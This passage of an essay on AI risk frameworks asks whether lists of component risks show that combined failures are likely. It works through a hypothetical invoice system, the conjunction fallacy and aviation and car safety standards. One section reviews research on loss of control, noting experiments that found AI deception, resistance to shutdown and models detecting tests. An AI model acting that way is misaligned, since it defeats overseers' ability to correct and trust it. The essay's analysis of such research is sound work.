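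For companies bound by the EU AI Act, the practical detail is expected to come from prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the package of standards that includes it. Until prEN 18228 is final, nobody can claim to comply with a settled text, and its wording on combinations may change. If the final version included a phrase requiring providers to examine sequences of events as well as individual hazards, it would give them a method for assessing the "overall" residual risk mentioned in Article 9.

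Outsiders may find it hard to follow what the drafters decide. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to raise the issue of openness with the bodies that write these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

NIST's nearest equivalent is Measure 2.6, under which an organisation demonstrates that the system it is about to deploy is safe, "can fail safely", and leaves a remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance. Measure 2.3 adds that test conditions should resemble those of real use. Together, these come close to requiring a test of the whole invoice process. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST explicitly allows organisations to select only some of its outcomes, so a company could skip both measures and still truthfully say that it uses the framework.

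| Framework | Names combinations as a risk? | Requires their analysis? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes, in general terms | No, though it calls for evidence that the whole system is safe | Voluntary; under revision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No, only a risk assessment | Published; supports certificates |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Partly: several causes, connectivity | No, guidance only | Published |
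| AI Act, Article 9 | No: "interaction" is between legal requirements | Partly: "overall" risk must be acceptable | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| prEN 18228 | Not settled | Not settled | Draft |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 3.3 | Partly: pathways to systemic risks | Partly: pathways, but not joint failures | Voluntary; in use |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Yes, cascades | No | Published December 2025 |
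| NIST draft taxonomy of attacks | Classifies attacks, not accidents | No | Open for comment until 18 December |

### An audit of three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a preprint, examined three such documents line by line to see how much protection organisations get when they treat them as security guides, as many do. The three were NIST's framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire from 2020.

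Five researchers read the texts independently between May 2023 and May 2024. They logged a "security concern" wherever a recommendation, carried out exactly as written, could weaken security. They then compared notes and dropped the concerns they could not agree on. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rated each concern's probability and severity and sorted the concerns by cause. Four industry experts reviewed a selection weighted towards the most serious concerns, and each needed the support of at least three experts to be kept.

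The team reported 136 concerns, of which 78 were in NIST's framework, 30 in the ICO's toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. (One of the paper's tables swaps the NIST and ALTAI figures.) The largest group, with 60 concerns, involved processes that the documents did not define well enough to follow. NIST's framework, for instance, calls for "regular tracking" without specifying how often or by what method. The ICO's toolkit suggests that organisations map where their data goes but does not require it.

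The paper's headline percentages deserve less confidence than its list of concerns. It states that NIST's framework leaves 69 per cent of identified risks "unaddressed", against 75 per cent for ALTAI and 80 per cent for the ICO's toolkit. By the paper's own formula, these figures are the share of logged concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high. Nobody measured whether any organisation had addressed them. The percentages also don't match the counts elsewhere in the paper, which are 49 serious concerns out of 78 for NIST, 17 out of 28 for ALTAI and 19 out of 30 for the ICO. Those counts put the three documents nearly level, at between 61 and 63 per cent. A later passage gives a third figure for NIST, 56 per cent.

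The paper links weaknesses in the text of NIST's framework to the 2015 data theft from the health insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare. These incidents are illustrations at best, because NIST published the framework in 2023 and neither company could have been following it.

The audit is also limited as evidence about combined failures. By its own account, it examined each document in isolation and assumed flawless implementation, whereas in practice several security controls interact. Its method can find a vague sentence but would miss two clear sentences whose controls fail under the same condition, as the invoice company's two models do when they encounter the confusing typeface. The audit supports the modest conclusion that a company can follow these documents and still have undefined processes. That is a reason to look for combined failures at such a company,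 but it is not evidence of how many there are.

### The case for general frameworks

The audit also concedes that the three documents may serve their intended purposes well. The ICO's toolkit exists to protect people's data rights, and ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI. The audit says problems begin when organisations rely on the documents for other purposes.

NIST could make a similar defence for leaving out pathways. It intended its framework to be "use-case agnostic", so that a hospital, a bank and a toy maker can all use it. Pathways depend on the particular system, and NIST cannot know, for example, that one company's checking model skips every number labelled "confirmed". Nor could it list every combination. A system with only ten components has 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, and each group can fail in more than one way. A framework that listed them all would be enormous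 and irrelevant to nearly every reader. NIST therefore says its outcomes are not a checklist and leaves the details to the people who know the system.

NIST adds that not every failure is preventable, and that organisations that expect to remove all risk may waste effort they should have spent on the worst failures. A small firm made to examine all 120 groups of three would probably fill in a box for each one without thinking hard about any of them.

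This is a good reason not to print a list of pathways, but a much weaker reason not to require a search for them. A rule such as "for each serious harm, identify the combinations of errors that could cause it" would apply equally to the bank, the hospital and the toy maker, and could be written without knowledge of their systems. By starting from the harm, the analyst would also avoid checking most of the 120 groups. At the invoice company, the harm is money in the wrong account, and an analyst working backwards from it would find the three-part failure in a few minutes. Standards for aircraft and cars already contain rules of roughly this kind.

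Such a rule would not guarantee safety. JPL's fault tree included the premature touchdown signal, and the Mars Polar Lander was still lost. But a company that has written down the pathway at least knows which test to run, which may not be clear from three separate rows in a spreadsheet.

Some of NIST's existing outcomes can limit the damage from a combination of failures that nobody predicted. Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to a previously unknown risk, and Manage 2.4 calls for a way to disengage or switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

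NIST is revising the 2023 text and could add a search for combinations. It could also put more specific advice in a "profile", a version of the framework for one sector or technology. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water, where one operator's failure can quickly spread to others.

According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), in its updated online version, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the last of these could unintentionally affect how the framework addresses combined failures. NIST's current text recommends diverse teams partly because people from different disciplines and backgrounds share assumptions more openly and so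 notice emerging risks. Cutting only the demographic language would change little, but cutting the whole recommendation would remove one of the framework's few practical ways of bringing hardware engineers together with the people who write the software.

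## Whether a list of component risks is evidence of the combined failure

Since a critic of the invoice company can cite an official document for each of its three weaknesses, it is tempting to conclude that a wrong payment will get past both models and the approver sooner or later. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Reliable sources document each component risk.
2. The components are connected in this system, so one component's error can reach the next, or one condition can affect several.
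3. Nothing reliably stops an error from passing between them.
4. Therefore, the combined failure is a real danger.

This argument is reasonable if "a real danger" means something that could happen. But a framework usually supports only the claim that the component risks are documented. Whether the components are connected depends on the deployment, and someone has to test it to find out whether anything stops the errors.

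### What the list leaves open

Even the documented risks are weaker evidence than they seem, because a list describes kinds of fault, not the state of one company's system. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues separate risk factors, conditions that make a failure more likely, from the failures themselves. An organisation can have a risk factor and still run its system successfully. If a critic discovers that the invoice company's two models come from the same family, that is a risk factor and a good reason to check whether they misread the same digits.

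The length of a list is even weaker evidence of the combined failure, because entries can overlap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the best-known catalogue of AI risks, the MIT AI Risk Repository, has many overlapping entries. Four entries about inattentive reviewers, for example, may all describe the same weakness.

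The components may not be connected. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations deliberately built systems of agents that work together. Coding tools were the main exception. Some customer-service systems used a "router" agent to pass each query to a specialist agent, but the specialist received the whole query and was often the only agent active, so misunderstandings between agents were unlikely. Most of a critic's list of multi-agent failures would not apply to such a company.

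Reid and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which a company designs an agent to deal with human customers or suppliers without noticing that some of them now use agents too. If the invoice company's suppliers start generating invoices with AI, its system gains a component that the company did not choose or test.

Some general evidence suggests that errors get through. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which one agent wrote a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. They also cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right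 than it might seem. However, the 60 per cent figure does not measure how often both models are wrong, and neither study tested the invoice company's models.

One effective safeguard is also enough to refute the claim that nothing stops the errors. Reid and colleagues list controls beside each failure, including a final check of the system's output against the original task and a period in which someone can cancel an action. A critic who quotes only the failures gives an incomplete account of the document. However, a company may not have installed the listed controls. Even if it has, a vendor can't show that they are sufficient just by counting them, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together.

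Even if the critic establishes all three premises, the conclusion includes no estimate of how often money would go astray. "A real danger" could describe something that happens twice a day or once a century.

### Six levels of evidence

The evidence for a combined failure falls into six levels, based on what people have observed. The levels distinguish a step in the pathway, such as a misread number, from a link between steps, such as a typeface that confuses both models.

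| Level | What exists | What it would look like at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the pathway | A diagram of a wrong number passing both checks |
| 2 | Separate observations of each step | The reading model misreads numbers; the checking model and the approver each miss some planted ones |
| 3 | Observations of each link | The checking model misses far more of the numbers that the reading model misread; the approver misses more after seeing a green tick |
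| 4 | The whole pathway, produced in a test | A planted invoice ends in a payment to the wrong test account |
| 5 | A near miss in real use | A real wrong number gets past both models, and the approver stops it |
| 6 | An incident | Money reaches the wrong account |

If an evaluator has measured the three error rates separately, the invoice company is at level 2. To reach level 3, the evaluator would need to examine the errors together. Suppose the checking model misses 1 in 100 wrong numbers chosen at random, but 40 in 100 of the reading model's own errors. That would be strong evidence of a link between the two models. The link between the checking model and the approver would need its own test. Even then, the two links might never both affect the same invoice, so running the whole process is a separate level.

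A near miss is an episode that went partway along a pathway and was stopped before it caused harm. For Level 5, at least one link should also have carried the error past a safeguard in real use. Otherwise, the company would reach that level every day, whenever the checking model caught an ordinary misreading.

The levels describe how directly people have observed a failure and are a poor guide to how often it happens. A failure at level 6 may have happened once in fifty years, while one at level 2 may be happening every week without anyone noticing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, similarly observes that one completed run can show that something is feasible but reveal little about rare, extreme outcomes. A pathway can also skip levels, because an accident can happen before anyone has diagrammed how it could.

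Flowcharts are typical level 1 evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses them to trace example scenarios of six large-scale risks from a hazard to a harm. One begins with a model that has dangerous biological knowledge and ends with mass casualties. The flowcharts are meant to show where somebody could intervene, and they can do that well even if the scenario never occurs.

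Security specialists already use a shorter scale. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of "technique maturity". A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a staged attack or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the catalogue by grade to help separate emerging threats from mature ones.

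These grades apply to single techniques. If real attackers have used three techniques in three unrelated incidents, all three are "realized", but a chain that joins them is still only at level 2.

### The same gap in a much larger risk

Research on loss of control over AI has a similar problem. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to it, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and had findings that would carry over to real use. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade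 that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

Uuk and colleagues gave most of the eight properties the same grade. They called replication "speculative" because the evidence was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness (whether a model can detect what it is and when it is being tested) leaned against that property. They then graded the combination, but they acknowledge that they did not model how the properties would work together.

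I don't think the overall grade follows. At one point the paper describes the eight properties as "necessary" for loss of control. If they are, the case for the whole can't be stronger than the case for its weakest part, and the verdict should be lower than "weakly plausible". If the properties merely contribute, as the paper says elsewhere, the verdict may be right, but it needs an argument about which combinations would be enough. (The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so newer models might also change the grades.)

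The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between component capabilities and their combination. It says that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the relevant capabilities in laboratories, but that loss of control would require several of them in combination, in sequence and over long periods in the real world. It judged that this was beyond the systems of the time. That judgement dates from February 2026 and may not hold for later systems, but the distinction still applies.

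### Two opposite mistakes

Citing a framework as proof that a combined failure happens is a mistake if the framework would read the same had the failure never happened. Reid and colleagues would have included fabricated answers, shared blind spots and overloaded reviewers whether the invoice company's three errors coincided every week or never, so their list can't help anyone decide between those two possibilities.

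A list of component risks is weak evidence of the combined failure. This pathway couldn't begin if language models never misread anything, so a documented misreading problem removes one reason for thinking the failure impossible. An entry that names the combination itself, as OWASP's entry on cascading failures does, is slightly stronger evidence. But showing that the failure is likely requires evidence about the links between the component risks.

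The other mistake is to dismiss a pathway because nobody can cite an incident. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) comes close to this when it describes the misalignment of superintelligent AI as hypothetical, with "zero empirical validation", and lists its current impact as "none observed". The lack of observed impact is a fair point about level 6, but "zero" is too strong for the levels below it. Several of the experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed found deception or resistance to shutdown, though under artificial conditions. The main claim of *Humanity in the Age of AI*, that surveillance and concentrated power are the more real dangers, is about priorities and could be correct even if there is some evidence for misalignment.

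Anyone who accepts only past incidents as evidence will be wrong about every accident that is the first of its kind. Before the Cruise collision, a sceptic could have pointed out that there was no public record of such an accident with a driverless car.

### Why a detailed scenario seems more likely than it is

People who describe a combined failure usually tell a story, and a good story has details. Unfortunately, details make a scenario easier to believe while making it less probable. The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance that either one happens:

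P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

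Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

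A common objection to the Linda result, that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", doesn't explain the forecasters' answers. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

The invasion made the suspension seem more likely because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person, which removed the causal connection,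 the share fell to 29 per cent.

Pathways are especially likely to produce this error because they consist of causes and effects. Suppose that 50 of the invoice company's million payments go to the wrong account in a year. In 20 of these cases, both models misread the same digit. In 3 of those 20, the invoice also came from a new supplier on a Friday afternoon while the approver was on the phone. The Friday story is the most convincing but covers the fewest payments. Counts make this fairly obvious, and Tversky and Kahneman found that people commit the fallacy much less often when they think in counts.

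According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge risks through scenarios tend to overrate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, compared with an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A vendor that studies only the Friday story may therefore overestimate the risk from that story and underestimate the total risk. If it then bans phone calls on Friday afternoons, it addresses at most 3 of the 50 payments.

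Detailed scenarios are still useful for testing. An evaluator can't test "something goes wrong with a payment", but can test whether both models misread a particular typeface. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Problems arise when people also use the same scenario to estimate the outcome's probability. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had a related concern that detailed risk models can give a false sense of accuracy when they are based on limited data. It is usually better to describe the pathway in detail for testers, but to estimate the broader harm when setting a budget.

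### Acting on weak evidence

The precautionary reply is that none of this matters much if the harm is severe enough. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not occurred and that near misses are poorly documented, so nobody can check the models against outcomes in the usual way. Waiting for those outcomes would defeat the models' purpose. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that weak evidence of a catastrophic risk calls for a structured search for better evidence, not dismissal or short-term alarm.

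The same reasoning applies to small harms. Suppose the invoice company would spend €30,000 a year phoning suppliers before paying into any new account, and each misdirected payment loses €10,000. The calls pay for themselves if they prevent three losses a year. The company expects about one such loss a year if the three components err independently, which isn't enough to justify the calls. But losses could be far more common if the two models share a blind spot, and the calls would then save much more than they cost. A €2,000 test for a shared blind spot is therefore worth buying at level 2, before the company knows whether the models have one.

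If a single wrong payment would cost the company €10 million, the calls would pay for themselves by preventing one such loss every 333 years. The company should then start phoning at once and run the test afterwards.

The main objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything, because the items on a long list can be combined into an enormous number of chains. The September 2025 version of ATLAS contained 66 attack techniques, which can be arranged into 274,560 different sequences of three. Most would make no sense as attacks, but if only one in a thousand did, there would be about 275 pathways, and a separate €30,000 safeguard for each would cost over €8 million a year. Anyone can also make the calculation favour action by adding a catastrophe to the end of a chain. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take extinction risks seriously, accept that not every imaginable scenario deserves equal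 priority, and would weigh the quality of the evidence, the plausibility of the causes and the other uses of the money.

I find this objection convincing against expensive measures aimed at a single pathway, but much less so against cheap tests or safeguards that work for many pathways. The value of the phone call to a supplier, for example, doesn't depend on which of the 275 stories is true. A company could reasonably adopt such measures at level 1 or 2 and ask for evidence of the links before paying for anything narrower, except where the harm would be irreversible.

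The disagreement is hardest to settle over that exception. Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly, so the evidence may stay weak even if the danger is real. They also want regulators to adjust the standard of evidence for risks with complicated causes, which tend to look less well supported than simple ones. This is a fair reason not to require that a catastrophe be fully demonstrated. But if the evidence would be weak whether or not the danger was real, its weakness isn't evidence of the danger either. The case for acting then has to rest on the severity of the harm and on theoretical arguments about how AI systems behave, and a longer list of component risks does not strengthen it.

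## Safety standards that require combinations to be analysed

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, its manufacturer must work out which combinations of faults could destroy it, including combinations that have never occurred, and show that each one is too rare to expect. Car makers follow standards with a similar aim. Standards can therefore require an analysis of combined failures that have not yet happened, though the main AI frameworks mostly do not. However, these rules depend on facts about aircraft and cars that may not hold for an AI agent.

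### The rule for airliners

The central US rule is 14 CFR 25.1309, part of the federal regulations on airliner design. Its current text, which appears in the Federal Aviation Administration's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires an aircraft's systems to meet safety limits when "evaluated separately and in relation to other systems". The invoice company's three spreadsheet rows, one for each component, would cover the separate evaluations. To evaluate the components in relation to each other, the company would also need the missing fourth row, for all three errors together.

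The limits depend on how bad the outcome would be. The figures below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one accepted way to comply.

| Rating | Typical effect | Required rarity | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
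| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a manufacturer normally can't avoid this requirement by showing that the failure is very unlikely. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. At the invoice company, nobody knows whether the two models and the approver tend to miss the same wrong numbers, so under the FAA's rule their misses would count as a single failure.

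The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure comes from a rough calculation made in the 1960s. British officials working on the certification of Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all system failures together. The officials then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this limit equally among them. The FAA still uses the result, but a manufacturer can't rely on a calculated probability alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

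The usual method for finding the combinations is in ARP4761A, a guide that the engineering body SAE International issued in December 2023. In outline:

1. Engineers list what the aircraft and each of its systems do. They ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, alone or together with others, and rate the severity.
2. For each serious outcome, they work backwards to the faults that could cause it, often with a fault tree.
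3. They look for reasons why supposedly independent faults might occur together. Two systems may sit side by side, a burst tyre may hit both, or both may contain the same design error.
4. They check the finished design against the limits.

Step 3 would give an analyst at the invoice company a good chance of finding the typeface that confuses both models. Step 1 also matters because failures that are minor or major by themselves can be catastrophic in combination, as the FAA warns.

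An entry in such an analysis is not evidence that the failure is likely, and the same is true of a list of AI risks. The FAA defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type, so manufacturers write long analyses of disasters they don't expect to happen.

Engineers can also leave a failure out of the analysis, but only if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it would not occur. They are not allowed to justify leaving it out with a probability calculation.

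### Faults that stay hidden

A backup is useful only if it is working when it is needed. Suppose the invoice company's checking model loses its connection to the supplier records and starts to pass every number without showing an error. Most numbers are right, so payments continue and nobody notices that the company has lost a safeguard. Aviation engineers call this a latent failure, one that goes undetected when it occurs.

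Before 2024, US rules did not stop the FAA from certifying an airliner with a latent failure that could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA's new rule took effect on 26 September 2024 and applies to new certification projects. It covers any catastrophe that results from two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- further protection would be impractical;
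- once a hidden failure is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", or about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour at most;
- the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The limit of one in a billion still applies to the combination. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is present, the other failure may happen no more than about once in a million flight hours.

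To estimate the chance that a failure is present but hidden, engineers multiply how often it happens by how long it could last before somebody checks. If the invoice company's connection silently breaks once every 1,000 days on average, testing it every day with a deliberately wrong number keeps that chance at about 1 in 1,000. With a test every 30 days, the chance could reach 3 in 100. The daily test takes little effort and detects a break whatever its cause.

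The FAA originally proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for a much wider group of hidden failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a hidden failure that could cause harm only in combination with two, three or four others. The FAA agreed and moved the figure for this wider group into its guidance. The strictest rule on hidden failures therefore stops at combinations of two, but the overall limit on catastrophes covers combinations of any size.

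### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The ratings in the table depend partly on assumptions about what people will do when something goes wrong, and such assumptions were a serious weakness in the analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes.

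Boeing had considered unwanted activation of MCAS and rated it "major", two levels below catastrophic, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a review by the US National Transportation Safety Board. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counteract it and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

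Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but the tests did not include the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off. In the real aircraft, that reading also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and triggered alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews of the two flights that crashed faced all of this at once, and neither carried out the memorised procedure when the nose first went down. A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and eventually switched off the motor that moves the tail, so Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond had some basis. But the NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from that assumption.

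The false reading was a common cause because it both set off the dangerous movement and distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct it. Boeing had tested the pilots' response to the movement without the distraction, which is similar to testing the invoice company's approver without the misleading green tick.

The "major" rating also allowed Boeing to make MCAS depend on one sensor at a time, because the bar on single failures applies only to catastrophes. The FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond too late, the rating would probably have been higher, and the design would have needed a second sensor or some other protection.

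The analysis also fell behind the design. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that the documents it sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. In their covering letter, they warn that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety", because rules can't address every way in which complex systems might interact. They also credit the certification process with a major part in an excellent safety record, a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The rule is useful, even though it does not prevent every combined failure.

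In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The agency still does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew responded correctly.

AI standards should not copy this last step. Pilots rarely face a particular emergency, but the invoice company's approver handles thousands of invoices a day. The company can measure how often the approver misses a wrong number, so it has much less excuse for assuming that the approver catches every one.

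### How car makers count faults

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in those systems. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D, with D the most serious. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* gives the corresponding limits on dangerous hardware failures as fewer than one in 100 million hours for D and fewer than one in 10 million hours for B and C. The limit for B is only a recommendation, and A has no limit.

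The standard also sorts failures by the number of faults they need. A single-point fault can cause the hazard by itself, while a dual-point failure needs two independent faults. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* gives a typical example of a dual-point failure, in which both a component and the mechanism meant to keep it safe have faults. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), engineers normally treat failures that need three or more faults as safe unless the car's safety design requires otherwise.

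This cut-off makes sense for reliable parts that fail independently. Suppose each part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and a mechanic repairs any failure before the next hour. Two particular parts will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, and three about once in a million billion. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three, so engineers who stop at pairs avoid a lot of work on events that should add almost nothing to the risk.

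The failure that matters at the invoice company takes three errors, so the same cut-off would exclude it. The arithmetic behind the cut-off does not apply there, because the components err far more often than car parts fail and their errors may not be independent.

ISO 26262 has safeguards against this mistake. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) quotes a clause that requires engineers to consider combinations of more than two faults when the safety design relies on redundant safety mechanisms. The checking model and the approver are both there to catch the same wrong number, so this clause would bring the three-part failure back into the analysis. The standard also treats dependent failures separately, because their joint probability is not the product of their individual probabilities. A committee that borrowed only the rule of thumb "ignore three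 or more" would leave out these two provisions, which make the rule safe to use.

Even in cars, the full analysis can become too large. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) observes that self-driving cars need far more powerful hardware than ordinary cars, so many of the standard's detailed techniques become very burdensome or impossible to apply. ISO marked the vocabulary part of the 2018 edition for revision in July 2024 and has a new working draft.

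### When nothing has broken

A car's camera can work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian in fog. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it excludes a system's normal performance from its scope (ISO, 2018). *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the risks this leaves uncovered, including systems failing to interpret their surroundings and drivers misusing them in foreseeable ways.

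ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), fills much of this gap. It is closer to the problems of AI than ISO 26262 is, because when a language model invents an account number, nothing has broken down.

The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
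| Known | Clear road, dry day | Thick fog that hides pedestrians from the camera |
| Unknown | Harmless situations nobody has considered | Dangerous situations nobody has considered |

Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or restricting its use, for instance by disabling self-driving in fog. To find unknown ones, they study the system's weaknesses, vary conditions in simulation, and drive for long periods on real roads. They can then address the dangerous scenarios they discover in the same ways.

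Because nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, the developer decides how much harm would be acceptable, for example no more per million kilometres than careful human drivers cause. The developer then works out how much driving without dangerous behaviour would be convincing evidence that the cars meet that limit, carries out the tests, and keeps monitoring the cars after they go on sale. The reasoning is that if unknown dangers were common on the roads used in the tests, enough driving would probably have revealed some.

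Test driving provides evidence about failures that nobody has described, which a list of component risks can't do, because it estimates how often trouble of any kind occurs. But the estimate depends on test roads that resemble the roads customers use, and on software that stays much the same afterwards. It also reveals little about dangers so rare that even a very long drive would miss them.

Some combined failures fall partly under each of the two car standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside a sensor. ISO 26262 covers the crack, which is a hardware fault, and ISO 21448 covers the moisture's effect on the sensor's view. If separate teams handle the two standards, each could reasonably think the other has dealt with the combined failure. The invoice company would have a similar problem if its software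 engineers looked after the broken connection to the supplier records and its AI team looked after the confusing typeface.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components in road vehicles. It covers wrong or inadequate outputs from the AI as well as design errors and hardware faults. Developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from what could go wrong with the whole vehicle, and they must also manage training data and monitor the component in use. Starting from the whole vehicle should help them find combinations, but the document covers only one kind of product, whose job is fairly well understood.

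ISO and IEC also published a technical report in 2024, TR 5469, on functional safety and AI outside the car industry. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that would give the necessary assurance. For Class III, they can't identify such methods. A general-purpose agent with broad access to tools would probably belong in Class III today. The report contains only guidance, and ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to add requirements.

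### What the rules need from a product

The aircraft and car rules work because the design stays fairly stable, and engineers know what the product is supposed to do and can estimate how often its parts fail. General-purpose AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

A bounded function can be complex inside. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complex, but it can fail in only a few ways. It can give a false alert, misleading information or no prediction at all. The invoice company's reading model is similar if it can only output an account number, which can be right, wrong or missing. An agent that writes and runs its own programs, sends emails and gives work to other agents has no such short list of possible failures. An analyst can still start from the harms, such as lost money or leaked data, and work backwards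 to their causes, but will have much less reason to believe that the analysis has covered every way those harms could happen.

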